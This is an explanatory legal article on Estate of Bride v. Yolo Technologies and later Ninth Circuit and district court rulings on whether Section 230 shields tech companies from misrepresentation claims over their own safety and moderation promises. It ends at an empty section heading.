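# Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies and liability for AI companies' safety claims

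## The Yolo app, the lawsuit and Section 230

In *The Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc* (Siler, 2024), a three-judge panel of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, allowed users of an anonymous messaging app to sue its maker over its promises to unmask and ban bullies. The panel barred their claims that the app's design was defective. People concerned with AI cite the case because it treated these two kinds of claim differently. AI companies make many safety claims, meaning public statements about how safe a product is or what the company does to prevent harm. The ruling supports an argument that a technology company can be liable for what it says about safety even where it is immune from liability for what its users post.

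### The app and its three statements

Yolo Technologies, a small company in Los Angeles, launched its app in May 2019 as an extension to Snapchat, the photo-messaging service. A Snapchat user posted a question or poll under their own name, and other people answered anonymously through Yolo. The recipient saw no account name, nickname or phone number unless the sender chose to "swipe up" and reveal it. In *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Han, Baum, Clark and colleagues, call this a "one-sided invisibility cloak". The recipient could reply only in public, on their own Snapchat story.

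Yolo marketed the app mainly to teenagers. The app carried a "Teen" rating in Google's app store. Some months after launch, Yolo changed the age rating to 17 and over, but it never checked anyone's age. The app topped the US download chart within a week of launch and had ten million active users within months. Yolo swore in a declaration that it had fewer than ten employees as of 2021 (the appeals court says "no more than ten"). The plaintiffs relied heavily on the resulting ratio of at least about a million users per employee.

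What Yolo told those users is the heart of the case. The plaintiffs' lawyers set out three statements in their amended complaint, Han, Baum, Romer-Friedman and colleagues (2022), in *The Estate of Carson Bride, et al. v. Yolo Technologies Inc*, which is the version both courts ruled on:

- A pop-up that filled the screen when someone first opened the app: "YOLO has no tolerance for objectionable content or abusive users." The next sentence of the pop-up was: "You'll be banned for any inappropriate usage."
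- The first screen of the app itself: "YOLO is for positive feedback only. No bullying." Directly after that came the threat to unmask: "If you send harassing messages to our users, your identity will be revealed."
- The app's page in the App Store: "Be kind, respectful, show compassion with other users, otherwise you will be banned."

The first complaint, *Bride et al. v. Snap Inc. et al* (Han, Baum and Buche, 2021), quotes the pop-up's wording as "inappropriate behavior", while the amended complaint and the courts have "inappropriate usage". That difference didn't affect the case, but the grammar mattered much more. In all three statements, "you" is the person who might misbehave, and the penalty depends on a condition, such as "harassing messages", that Yolo never defined.

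### The lawsuit

Carson Bride, a 16-year-old from Oregon, died by suicide in June 2020 after what the plaintiffs describe as months of abusive messages on Yolo and on LMK, a similar app. His mother, Kristin Bride, sued on May 10, 2021, for his estate and for herself, joined by the Tyler Clementi Foundation, an anti-bullying charity. Three teenagers identified as A.K., A.C. and A.O. joined in June 2022, alleging similar abuse, and the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone who had used either app between the ages of 13 and 17.

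They alleged that Yolo routinely failed to unmask or ban users, even after receiving reports of abuse. A.K. used the app's "Contact Us" form to ask Yolo to identify the people bullying her and got no response. Carson's parents wrote through the same form two weeks after his death. In September 2020 they wrote to the address Yolo gave for law enforcement matters, but the address was invalid and the message bounced. They also copied customer support and got an automatic reply promising an answer, but none came. In December the head of a children's advocacy group contacted Yolo's chief executive on LinkedIn on their behalf, without result. Kristin Bride's last attempt later that month also failed.

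The amended complaint also quotes reviews from Apple's app store. In the month of the launch, one reviewer wrote that they had reported abusive messages and then "waited to see whose name it would be". The conversation disappeared and no name came up. One review proves little about how ten million people understood the threat to bullies, but it is evidence that someone outside the lawsuit read it as a promise to the bullies' targets.

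The original suit named three companies: Yolo, Lightspace (the maker of LMK) and Snap, which owns Snapchat. The case against Snap also rested partly on a safety promise. Snap's published rules for extensions treated "inadequate safeguards" against bullying as unacceptable, and the plaintiffs alleged that Snap did not enforce those rules. Snap suspended both apps within 48 hours of the filing. In March 2022 it announced a ban on anonymous messaging extensions, and that June it left the case after a settlement. The suit had therefore achieved a good part of its practical aim before any judge ruled on it. Compensation was still unresolved, as was the concern that the apps would return on another platform.

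### Two theories of liability

The plaintiffs' claims fall into two groups, misrepresentation and product liability, and the appeals court treated the groups differently.

Misrepresentation is a false statement, made knowingly or carelessly, that someone justifiably relies on and is harmed by. Each part of that definition is something a plaintiff has to establish:

1. *A false statement.* Yolo said that it would ban and unmask abusers. A promise concerns the future, so failing to keep it does not by itself make it a lie. The plaintiffs needed to show that Yolo's words were false when Yolo used them, and this is where the tiny staff came in: a company that could not police ten million users had perhaps never meant to try.
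2. *Materiality.* The statement must concern something that would matter to the person deciding. Few would dispute that protection from bullying matters to a teenager choosing a messaging app, or to a parent.
3. *Knowledge or carelessness.* For fraudulent misrepresentation the company must have known that the statement was false. For negligent misrepresentation it is enough that the company was careless about whether it was true. The plaintiffs pleaded both.
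4. *Intent.* The company must have meant people to rely on the statement. In the fraud claim, Han and colleagues alleged that Yolo intended to deceive teenagers into downloading the app.
5. *Justified reliance.* The plaintiff must have acted on the statement, and have been reasonable in doing so. The amended complaint asserts that "every user" read the statements and relied on them, which is a bold thing to say about ten million strangers.
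6. *Harm.* The reliance must have led to the injury. A.C. and A.O. say that they stopped using the app once they understood that Yolo's statements were untrue, which suggests how the link would run: with the truth at the outset, they would have stayed away.

The plaintiffs added claims under several states' consumer protection statutes, which prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices and are often enforced by a state attorney general. At a hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyer agreed that all the state-law claims were essentially about misrepresentation.

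Puffery is a common defense to claims of this kind. It covers praise or assurance too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, which is therefore not actionable. "We care deeply about your safety" is puffery, but "We delete every reported message within a day" is not, because anyone can check whether the company does it. Yolo's statements fall between these examples because banning and unmasking are definite acts, while "inappropriate usage" could mean almost anything.

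Product liability covers harm from a product that is defectively designed or made, or sold without adequate warning. It does not require a false statement or reliance on one. The plaintiffs argued that anonymity itself was the defect. Under the test they invoked, a design is defective when its benefits do not outweigh its dangers, and they pointed to a decade of teenage deaths linked to earlier anonymous services such as Formspring, ask.fm and Yik Yak. They said Yolo could have offered the same questions and polls with names attached, at no extra cost. They also faulted the company for not warning teenagers and parents.

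Yolo could have avoided the misrepresentation claims by describing its practices accurately or, in the words of the amended complaint, "by not making such statements at all". Saying nothing is no defense to a product liability claim that the app was dangerous, and it may even hurt the company if the claim is failure to warn.

The theories are also in some tension. The plaintiffs alleged that nobody could have made an anonymous app reasonably safe for minors in 2019. If that is right, Yolo would have been unsafe even if it had kept every promise. The plaintiffs replied that the broken promises added to the risk, which is plausible but does not show how much of the harm to blame on the promises and how much on the design.

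### Section 230 and the 2023 dismissal

Yolo's main defense was Section 230, the 1996 US law under which courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of content supplied by someone else. Congress passed it because the older law discouraged online services from removing offensive material. Under that law, a publisher that edited its pages was responsible for anything unlawful in them. A New York court applied the rule to an online message board because the board had deleted some offensive posts and left others up. Online services then faced what the Ninth Circuit calls a "grim choice". They could filter some material and risk liability for whatever they missed, or filter nothing and let abuse continue.

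The law's key provision, subsection (c)(1), bars courts from treating an "interactive computer service" (an online service) or its users as "the publisher or speaker" of material from "another information content provider". This makes the person who writes a post responsible for it, rather than the service that carries it. Subsection (c)(2) protects the removal of objectionable material. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws, and every claim against Yolo was brought under state law.

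The Ninth Circuit applies (c)(1) through a three-part test from an earlier case, *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). A defendant is immune if:

1. it is a provider or user of an interactive computer service;
2. the plaintiff's state-law claim seeks to treat it as a publisher or speaker; and
3. the information at issue came from someone else.

Yolo clearly met the first part of the test because its app carries messages between users. On the third part, other users had written the abusive messages, although Yolo had written its own three statements. The hard question, under the second part, was whether suing a company for not doing what it said it would do about bullies treats it as the publisher of the bullies' messages.

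The plaintiffs' lawyers argued on appeal that Congress meant to protect good-faith efforts to remove offensive material, and that Yolo had made none. This argument is persuasive about the law's purpose but weaker as a reading of (c)(1), which doesn't require good faith, so even a service that moderates nothing can claim its protection.

In January 2023 the trial judge ruled for Yolo in *Bride v. Snap Inc* (Slaughter, 2023), dismissing the whole complaint with prejudice, so the plaintiffs could not amend it and try again. On the design claims, he reasoned that a duty to remove anonymity would force Yolo to make every post traceable to a known person, and that choices about how a site is set up are choices about content. He dealt with the misrepresentation claims more briefly, writing that there would be no case about false advertising if users had never posted anything harmful, so those claims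 too depended on other people's content. He was right about cause and effect, but the appeals court later held that this was not the right test.

Both the dismissal and the 2024 ruling that partly reversed it concerned a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end a case at the start. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, disregards bare conclusions, and asks only whether those facts would make a plausible claim. No one testifies or weighs evidence, so even the assertion about what "every user" read goes largely untested. Neither ruling therefore found that Yolo lied, or that Carson Bride or anyone else relied on its words.

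The appeals court let the misrepresentation claims go forward, but it held only that Section 230 did not bar them. In February 2025, Judge Slaughter found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged false representations (Bloomberg Law, *Yolo Must Face Misrepresentation Claim in On-Line Bullying Suit*, 2025). He nevertheless dismissed the claims in May 2026, although Yolo was no longer defending itself. Law professor Goldman, a critic of the appeal ruling, thinks the defects were obvious from the complaint (*The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up*, 2026).

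## The 2024 appeal ruling: the promise claims survived, the design claims did not

On August 22, 2024, a unanimous panel revived the misrepresentation claims and upheld the rest of Judge Slaughter's dismissal. Judge Eugene Siler, visiting from another federal appeals court, wrote the opinion. He insisted that it broke no new ground, and he relied on earlier Ninth Circuit decisions for both parts of the ruling, chiefly *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, which set out the three-part test for immunity.

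### The promise in Barnes v. Yahoo

Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend set up fake profiles of her on Yahoo and posted nude photographs there without her consent. She asked Yahoo to remove them. Yahoo's director of communications promised over the phone to handle it personally, but nothing happened. Barnes sued for negligent undertaking and promissory estoppel. The first claim relied on Oregon law, under which anyone who takes on a service that another person needs for protection must perform it carefully. Promissory estoppel lets a person enforce a promise they reasonably relied on, even without a full contract.

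In *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.* (2009), both claims faulted Yahoo for leaving the profiles up, but the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred only the negligence claim. The judges reasoned that Yahoo had taken on the job of removing content, which is what publishers do, so holding it liable for doing that badly would treat it as a publisher. The promise claim survived because a promise is separate from the act promised: a company can make a promise and then do nothing. Yahoo's duty to Barnes came from its promise, and it would have been the same kind of duty if Yahoo had promised something unrelated to publishing.

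Both claims would have punished Yahoo for the same inaction, but they differ in who could sue. In their *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay as Amici Curiae* (2023), EPIC, a privacy research center, and Fairplay, a children's media watchdog, supported the Yolo plaintiffs and pointed out that anyone harmed by content Yahoo failed to remove could have brought the negligence claim. Yahoo could have protected itself only by no longer removing content at all, a choice Congress wanted to spare online services. Only Barnes could have brought the promise claim, because Yahoo had made the promise to her.

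The judges also told Yahoo that to avoid such claims, it "need only disclaim any intention to be bound." The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, reported that the privacy scholar Daniel Solove feared services would weaken their promises to remove harmful content to keep their immunity. In December 2009, the trial court refused to dismiss Barnes's promise claim, according to the Digital Media Law Project.

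### The two questions from Calise v. Meta

Siler took his method from *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), a Ninth Circuit case he had helped decide eleven weeks before the Yolo ruling. The plaintiffs were Facebook users who had fallen for fraudulent ads. Anastasia Groschen received a toy that looked nothing like the one advertised, and Christopher Calise paid for a car engine kit that never arrived. Meta had promised in its terms of service to combat harmful conduct, including fraud. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta instead courted advertisers in China while knowing that nearly 30 percent of their ads broke its rules.

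Meta asked for a "but-for" test, under which Section 230 would bar any claim that could not exist without content from third parties. Judge Slaughter had reasoned in much the same way about Yolo. The panel refused, as earlier panels had, because publishing other people's content lies behind nearly everything a social media company does. It told courts to examine the legal duty behind each claim by asking two questions:

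1. *Where does the duty come from?* If it comes from something other than the company's status as a publisher, such as an agreement or its role as a product designer, Section 230 does not apply.
2. *What does the duty require the company to do?* If the company must monitor third-party content or face liability, Section 230 bars the claim.

The contract claims survived because they rested on Meta's duty to keep its promises. The negligence and unjust enrichment claims failed because Meta could meet the duties they alleged only by vetting its advertisers' ads. The panel left the trial judge to decide whether the terms of service were an enforceable contract.

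The second question is narrower than it seems. It comes from *HomeAway v. Santa Monica*, a 2019 case about a city ordinance that stopped rental sites from processing bookings for unregistered homes. The sites argued that they would in practice have to take the listings down or fill their pages with homes nobody could book. The court answered that the ordinance required them only to refuse the bookings. Siler applied this reasoning in a footnote to the Yolo opinion. For immunity to attach at this step, he wrote, removing or policing content "must be the only option" open to the company.

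The two questions can produce opposite results. Yahoo's promise to Barnes required it only to remove the profiles, so on a literal reading the second question would have barred the claim that *Barnes* allowed. In *Calise*, the Ninth Circuit did not apply the second question to the contract claims once it had found a promise. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote that opinion, also wrote a separate one urging the court to reconsider the monitoring rule. He doubted that Congress meant to protect a company that knows about the unlawful content it carries, since a bookseller in that position would have no such protection.

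### Yolo's promises

The misrepresentation claims were easy for Siler to decide on the first question because Yolo's duty came from its promise. Yolo had told everyone who downloaded the app that it would unmask and ban abusers, which he found "sufficiently analogous" to Yahoo's promise to Barnes.

On the second question, Siler said only that moderating content was one possible way for Yolo to keep its word. He did not list the others. Yolo could have revealed a bully's name without changing the message. EPIC and Fairplay argued that it could also have answered the complaints it received, which were private messages to the company, much like the booking requests in *HomeAway*. And Yolo could have left the statements out, which is enough to meet a duty not to deceive. On that view, the Yolo claims are easier to defend on the second question than Barnes's promise claim is. Siler blurred the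 point by writing that the plaintiffs wanted to "enforce that promise", when they had pleaded that the statements were false.

Yolo had made a respectable argument to the contrary. In its answering brief, YOLO Technologies (2023) argued that the claims amounted to a complaint that it should have stopped users from posting objectionable things. It relied on *Beckman v. Match.com*, in which a woman attacked by a man she had met through a dating site sued over the site's statements about its safety. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that misrepresentation claim in 2016, holding that it targeted Match's role as a publisher. Siler's opinion is weaker for not mentioning *Beckman*. The decision was unpublished and did not bind him, but it was the closest case Yolo had on the facts.

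Yolo also pointed to the plaintiffs' admission that monitoring messages might be the most practical way to comply. After *HomeAway*, this admission did not help Yolo much, because the most practical way to comply need not be the only one.

Siler left Yolo free to argue later that it never meant the plaintiffs to rely on its statements, or that the statements "were not promises made to Plaintiffs but instead warnings to ..." The wording of the notices supports the second argument because it addressed the would-be bully.

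He called these possible defenses, but the plaintiffs had to establish intent and reliance themselves before Yolo needed any defense. Goldman's *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos* correctly made this objection within days of the ruling. Goldman also doubted that Yolo had made a "representation" at all. He thought the notices looked like rules for posting, with a frightening penalty attached to encourage good behavior.

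### Why the design claims failed

The product liability claims accused Yolo of designing a defective app, of negligence, and of failing to warn users about the danger. Siler thought all of them tried to hold Yolo responsible for what its users wrote. The plaintiffs said the app posed an unreasonable risk of harm, and he asked, "What is that harm but the harassing and bullying posts of others?"

The plaintiffs' best precedent on design was the Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in a speeding car shortly after one of them opened Snapchat, which had a filter that displayed a user's speed. Many users believed that Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour. The court let the parents of two of the men sue because Snap's duty came from its role as a product designer, and the claim did not depend on any message that anyone sent. EFF, a digital rights group,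 likewise said that a design claim survives if it does not blame the service for what users create with its tools.

Siler used that line against the Yolo plaintiffs. Snapchat's filter had encouraged speeding, while Yolo's anonymity encouraged people to send messages, and those messages caused the harm. The difference is real, because the crash in *Lemmon* could have happened even if nobody had ever posted a photograph, whereas Yolo would have hurt nobody without the abusive messages.

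His other reasons are less convincing. He refused to treat anonymity as inherently dangerous, because so much online speech depends on it and because websites rarely check anyone's identity. That reasoning may well be sound, but it supports the view that the app was not defective, which is a separate question from whether Section 230 protects it. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss would normally wait for evidence before deciding whether the app was defective.

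EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Recognizes Section 230 Not a Get-Out-of-Jail-Free Card* (2024), published on the day of the ruling, welcomed the holding on promises but complained that the design claims had not received the same careful analysis. The complaint has merit. Yolo could have removed anonymity without reading, editing or deleting any messages, so moderating content was not the only option. If the duty also came from Yolo's role as a designer, as in *Lemmon*, both questions should have favored the plaintiffs. The design claims failed because all the harm came through other people's words, a reason uncomfortably close to the but-for test the court had just rejected again.

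To support their failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiffs cited *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). The owners of Model Mayhem, a networking site for models, allegedly knew that two men were using it to lure women to fake auditions and rape them. They did not warn the plaintiff, who became a victim. Section 230 did not protect the owners, because they could have warned her without changing anything on the site. Siler wrote that "We cannot hold YOLO responsible for the unfortunate realities of human nature." He distinguished the earlier case because Model Mayhem's owners knew of a particular scheme, whereas Yolo knew only that people might be cruel to each other, as they might be anywhere online.

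This argument, too, is stronger on whether Yolo owed anyone a warning than on whether it was immune. Yolo could have posted a notice reading "anonymous messages on this app may be abusive" without removing any messages. Weeks earlier, the *Calise* panel, which included Siler, had remarked that claims against Meta might have fared better if they had faulted the company for failing to warn about fraudulent ads.

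Judge Slaughter had relied most heavily on *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019). In that case, a man used an anonymous website to find a heroin dealer and died because the drug contained fentanyl. The site's software had recommended groups to users and alerted them to new posts. His mother argued that these features had steered him toward drugs, but the court held that they were neutral tools for carrying other people's content.

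Siler considered *Dyroff* relevant but not decisive, because its reasoning on Section 230 had not rested on anonymity. Still, it clearly weakened the plaintiffs' case. The site in *Dyroff* was more active than Yolo, which recommended nothing and supplied a blank text box for users to write to each other directly. If that site was immune, it was hard to see why Yolo should not be.

The design ruling is also narrow, deciding only that a plaintiff cannot get around Section 230 by pointing to anonymity alone. Until their final brief on appeal, the plaintiffs had argued that anonymity by itself was the defect. In that brief, they argued instead that several features of the app together created the liability. Siler struck the new argument because it came too late, but noted that the plaintiffs could still ask the trial court for permission to amend their complaint. The court therefore did not decide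 whether a claim about a combination of features would survive.

### Goldman's objections

Goldman approved of the design ruling but thought the promise ruling was a disaster. He argued that plaintiffs who cannot sue over a company's moderation decisions will now sue over what the company said about those decisions, which he called "a distinction without a difference."

That is too strong if taken literally. If two anonymous apps were identical and never banned anyone, but only one told teenagers that it bans bullies, a teenager who chose that app because of its assurance would have a grievance that the other app's users would not. Under Siler's ruling, only the company that made the claim could be liable. Goldman's more specific objections are harder to answer.

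Goldman began by distinguishing *Barnes*. Yahoo had made its promise to one person in response to an individual request, while Yolo's notices went to everyone who opened the app. Siler replied briefly that Yolo had repeated its promise to these plaintiffs several times, that they had relied on it, and that the law gives weight to a company's outward intention to create an expectation. On immunity, *Calise* had already greatly weakened Goldman's position, because Meta's terms of service also went to every Facebook user. His point is much stronger as an argument about reliance, because someone who has a named executive's word about a particular profile has far more reason to depend on it than someone reading a pop-up on a free app.

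Goldman also saw a contradiction with *Calise*, where the panel had thrown out a claim under California's unfair competition law. He read it as a false-advertising claim, based on a promise just as the contract claims were, and asked how Section 230 could bar one and allow the other. Siler did not address the point. The answer seems to be that the claim in *Calise* concerned the scammers' advertisements, whereas Yolo wrote its own notices. The Ninth Circuit described the duty behind the *Calise* claim as one to prevent fraud by third parties, and warned that Section 230 would be "a dead letter" if users could recover for third-party advertising. Before either ruling, EPIC and Fairplay had similarly argued that a claim about a company's own misleading statements does not treat the company as the publisher of anyone else's. The two cases can be reconciled, though the passage in *Calise* is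 short and clumsy enough to explain Goldman's reading.

He worried most that any statement on a website could now support a lawsuit. Siler disagreed, writing that the decision did not "make all violations of their own terms of service into actionable claims" and that any liability had existed since *Barnes*. EPIC and Fairplay added that plaintiffs must still plead a valid claim and win it, and that companies can protect themselves by not making promises they won't keep.

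Goldman had anticipated both replies. He considered it impractical for a company to remove every promise-like phrase from its site, because such language appears in so many places and plaintiffs' lawyers are determined to find it. He also expected most of these suits to fail after a lot of expensive litigation. His example was Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that lost part of its immunity defense but won eight years after the suit began, because it had broken no law. He predicted that the Yolo plaintiffs would probably lose too, and they did lose in the trial court.

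Later events in *Calise* give his worry some support. Goldman, in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*, reported that the trial judge found it plausible that Meta had broken its promise to "take appropriate action" against harmful content. The promise was vague, but it was enough to keep the case going. By August 2026 the dispute was back at the Ninth Circuit, where NCLC, a consumer group, urged the judges in its *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026) to side with the users on a related claim that Meta had acted in bad faith.

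Companies may respond by promising less, as Solove feared in 2009. EPIC and Fairplay were content with that, because users who know a company won't help them can look for help elsewhere. This holds for an adult who reads the terms before signing up, but it is less reassuring for a 14-year-old who installs an app because everyone else at school is using it.

Nobody answered Goldman's objection that several California state courts have applied Section 230 to breach-of-contract claims over moderation. In one case, an appeals court held that Google was immune for leaving videos of animal abuse on YouTube, and said that courts had given *Barnes* a limited scope. Siler did not discuss these decisions, and a federal appeals court does not have to follow state judges on the meaning of a federal law. But whether Section 230 bars a Californian's claim over a broken moderation promise may now depend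 on whether a state or federal court hears the case.

### The denials of further review

Goldman expected both sides to ask a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case. The court denied rehearing later in 2024. The plaintiffs then went to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case on March 24, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Won’t Review Teens’ App Defect Claims Against Yolo* (2025) reported. According to MediaPost's *SCOTUS Turns Away Cyberbullying Victims*, the justices gave no reason, as is usual. Such a refusal sets no precedent and implies no view of the merits. The plaintiffs had asked only about the design claims, so the justices were not reviewing the ruling on the promise claims, and it remained binding on federal trial courts throughout the Ninth Circuit.

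## How later courts treated safety promises, including Yolo's own

The Ninth Circuit limited its Yolo ruling less than six months later in *Doe v. Grindr Inc* (February 2025), which concerned a much vaguer assurance than any of Yolo's.

### Grindr's "safe and secure environment"

Grindr is a dating app for gay and bisexual men that matches people who are near each other. Users must be over 18, but the company doesn't check. In spring 2019 a 15-year-old boy in Canada signed up by saying he was an adult, and over four days the app matched him with four men. He alleges that each of them raped him. Three of the men later received criminal sentences.

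Suing as John Doe, he faulted the app's design and its lack of warnings, and he brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Grindr had described its product as "designed to create a safe and secure environment" for the people using it. The judges held that Section 230 barred all his state-law claims, and they gave two reasons for rejecting the one about the statement:

1. The sentence was not a specific promise like Yahoo's to take down the fake profiles or Yolo's to unmask harassers. It described Grindr's moderation policy, so Section 230 protected it.
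2. It was too general to enforce.

The second reason is easy to accept, since nobody could say exactly what Grindr had to do to keep its word, but it has little to do with immunity. The judges also said they were deciding the appeal on Section 230 alone and not considering Grindr's argument that Doe had pleaded his claims badly, so it is unclear how much weight this reason carries.

The first reason is hard to reconcile with the Yolo ruling, in which Siler asked where the company's duty came from. A duty not to mislead people about your own app has the same source whether the misleading sentence is precise or vague, and Grindr wrote this sentence itself. The sentence doesn't mention moderation, and a parent might well take it to mean that Grindr keeps children out. The judges also described the earlier cases as enforcing promises "unrelated to" the company's role as a publisher, but Yahoo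 had promised to take down profiles, which is very close to publishing.

Together, the two rulings favor vague safety promises, because a company that tells users what it will do to an abuser risks a lawsuit, while one that only tells them they are safe may be immune. Goldman compared the two decisions in *First Amendment Doesn't Apply to Descriptions of Content Moderation Practices* and wrote that he did not know where the Ninth Circuit's law now stood.

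### Rules and practices in Bogard v. TikTok

A federal trial judge in San Jose tried to draw this distinction more carefully. Joann Bogard, Annie McGrath and a third woman had spent years reporting videos of choking challenges and other dangerous material to YouTube and TikTok. They said the companies' automated replies found a violation in fewer than 5 percent of the videos. They sued for the distress of reporting videos to no effect, and alleged that both companies had lied about how they handle reports.

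Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed their first complaint in February 2025 and let them try again. In Google and TikTok's *Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2025), the companies argued that the new version repeated a theory she had already rejected. She heard argument that July and ruled on December 15, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*. The plaintiffs challenged seven statements, which she sorted roughly as follows:

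| Kind of statement | Example | Could it support a misrepresentation claim? | Did Section 230 bar the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about content | TikTok does not allow dangerous games or dares | No. A rule against something is not a claim that the platform is free of it | Yes |
| Testimony to the Senate | TikTok had found no evidence of a "black out challenge" | Not for these plaintiffs | Yes |
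| What happens to reports and harmful videos | "every report that is sent to TikTok is checked" | Yes, if the plaintiffs had relied on it | No |

DeMarchi called the last group the "review and remove" statements and found them "a closer call". The companies argued that these statements could be neither true nor false, because removal depended on their own judgment about what broke the rules. She disagreed, because the plaintiffs alleged that videos which "clearly" broke the rules had stayed up, and at this stage she had to read the complaint in their favor. Read that way, the statements were claims of fact about what the companies did with reports.

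Her reasoning on Section 230 improves on Siler's. The companies could in theory meet their duty not to mislead users by changing their statements and leaving their moderation alone, even though the plaintiffs really wanted them to review reports properly. In February she had held that Section 230 barred the misrepresentation claims as first pleaded, so repleading helped the plaintiffs on this point. She also held that the First Amendment did not protect these statements.

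DeMarchi still dismissed the case, without giving the plaintiffs another chance to amend. None of the women alleged that she had seen and acted on any of the "review and remove" statements, and their lawyers barely answered the companies' argument about this. The plaintiffs did say they had relied on the lists of forbidden content, but those statements could not support a claim.

The line between a rule and a practice is less clear than the table suggests. YouTube had also said that it used human reviewers and machine learning to enforce its guidelines and applied them "to everyone equally". DeMarchi treated that statement as a policy, but it reads like a description of what YouTube does, one that evidence could disprove.

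### Yolo's First Amendment defense

The Yolo case had meanwhile returned to Judge Slaughter. On February 21, 2025, three days after the Grindr decision, he found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged false representations. In the same ruling, he rejected Yolo's argument that the suit would interfere with its constitutional right to choose its own moderation policy.

He reasoned that Yolo had not explained how an app for chatting and sending polls was expressive in the way Twitter is. He also reasoned that whether Yolo could honor its own statements, and meant to, was separate from any right to control its platform.

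Goldman rightly thought the first reason made no sense, because people express themselves in chats as much as in tweets. Against the second, he argued that even false statements and advertising get some constitutional protection. He also cited *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which he read as applying the strictest constitutional test to laws that make services enforce their stated policies. That objection is weaker, because a law that orders a company to enforce its rules controls what it publishes, while a misrepresentation claim lets it have any rules it describes honestly. But it can be hard for a court to decide whether the description was honest, a problem Slaughter ran into a year later.

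### Why an unopposed case failed

Yolo then stopped paying its lawyers and stopped defending itself. The plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, which a court can enter against a defendant who stops contesting the case. They also asked Slaughter to certify a class, so that a few named plaintiffs could sue on behalf of all affected users.

When a defendant defaults, the court generally accepts the facts in the complaint, but it must still decide whether they state a valid claim, and it has discretion to deny default judgment. Slaughter denied it twice, in orders that Goldman quotes at length.

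In the first, on March 16, 2026, Slaughter wrote that he was "hard pressed" to find several elements of a misrepresentation claim in the complaint. He doubted that Yolo's notices were promises to future victims, that Yolo knew it was making false promises to them, or that it intended them to rely on the notices. He also saw a serious question about whether the notices were puffery.

The First Amendment also came up again. Suppose Yolo had stayed in the case and said it had read some of the messages and decided they broke no rule. A judge who overruled that decision would be second-guessing Yolo's editorial judgment, which the First Amendment may protect. This is a fair concern about borderline messages, but it matters much less if the company never looked at any messages.

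The plaintiffs renewed their motion for judgment against Yolo in April. According to MLex's *Plaintiffs renew motion for judgment against Yolo in US product-liability case* (2026), they reminded Slaughter that he had already ruled on their allegations after hearing from both sides. They also proposed a class of people aged 13 to 17 who had used the app in the United States since May 2019 and had been shown its standard notices.

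On May 11, Slaughter denied both motions and declined to allow a third attempt, as Bloomberg Law's *Anonymous Messaging App Escapes Deceptive Ad Suit Over Bullying* (2026) reported. He also dismissed the case, which left the plaintiffs free to appeal, and Goldman presumed they would.

Citing *Bogard*, Slaughter first set aside "No bullying" and similar phrases as statements of policy, which could not be false. That left the threats to ban and unmask users, whose conditions were undefined. He found these conditions too vague because they were as subjective as the standards the *Bogard* plaintiffs had tried to enforce, "meaningful" review and "accurate enough" removal.

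This is the least convincing part of his decision. DeMarchi had faced much the same objection in December and rejected it for the "review and remove" statements, because some videos break the rules on any reading. Some messages are also harassment on any reading. Moreover, the plaintiffs' main complaint was that Yolo lacked the means to carry out its threats. If that was true, the threats were empty however one defines harassment, and no court would need to decide which borderline messages qualify.

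The judge's next reason, that Yolo addressed its threats only to bullies, is better. MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Anonymous Messaging App In Cyberbullying Suit* quotes his conclusion that "Yolo is speaking directly to bullies." Siler had left this argument open in 2024.

The plaintiffs had to show that Yolo meant the bullies' future targets to take its threat to punish bullies as a commitment to them, and Slaughter found too few facts in the complaint to support that. Everyone who opened the app saw the notices, including those targets, and such a threat can reassure them, but that is not quite enough to show what Yolo intended.

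**Doubtful reliance.** He also found it implausible that the plaintiffs were justified in relying on Yolo to protect them when they used the app. He gives little separate explanation in the passages Goldman quotes, but the point seems to follow from the others, since it is risky to depend on a vague notice addressed to someone else.

The original class was supposed to contain 26 million users, a figure that Goldman says rested partly on "vibes". Both that class and the April version included people whom nobody had bullied, as well as the bullies themselves. Slaughter also worried that Kristin Bride would focus on her claim over her son's death and neglect everyone else's claims.

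Reliance was a more general obstacle. When a company makes the same plain factual claim to every customer, such as Slaughter's example, "this moisturizer is oil-free," a court may infer that they all relied on it. Yolo's statements were conditional, so a court would have to look at each user's messages to decide whether Yolo had broken its promise to that user. This would be a problem for any class action over a conditional safety promise. It would not by itself have defeated the named plaintiffs' claims, which failed for the other reasons.

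### Did the 2024 ruling raise false hope?

Goldman saw the result as vindication. He argued that the Ninth Circuit had given the victims "false hope" by reviving the case, and that they had then spent more time, money and emotional energy on an inevitable defeat. By his count, the court has removed Section 230 protection in this way at least a dozen times, "each time benefiting no one."

Immunity and merits are separate questions, and Siler's panel decided only the first. If it had granted immunity because these notices were a weak basis for a lawsuit, a company that told a precise and deliberate lie about its moderation would have gained the same immunity. In *Bogard*, DeMarchi held that Section 230 did not protect the "review and remove" statements, but still dismissed the claims about them because nobody had relied on the statements.

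This answers Goldman's legal objection but not his concern about the burden of litigation. Nearly 21 months passed between the appeal ruling and the final dismissal, and the plaintiffs might have collected nothing even if they had won, since Goldman doubts that anyone was left to pay. But Slaughter caused some of that delay. He let the claims go forward in February 2025, then found the notices inadequate in May 2026, although they had not changed. An earlier ruling on the merits would have spared the plaintiffs more than a year of litigation without giving any company a broader immunity.

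### The states' case against Meta

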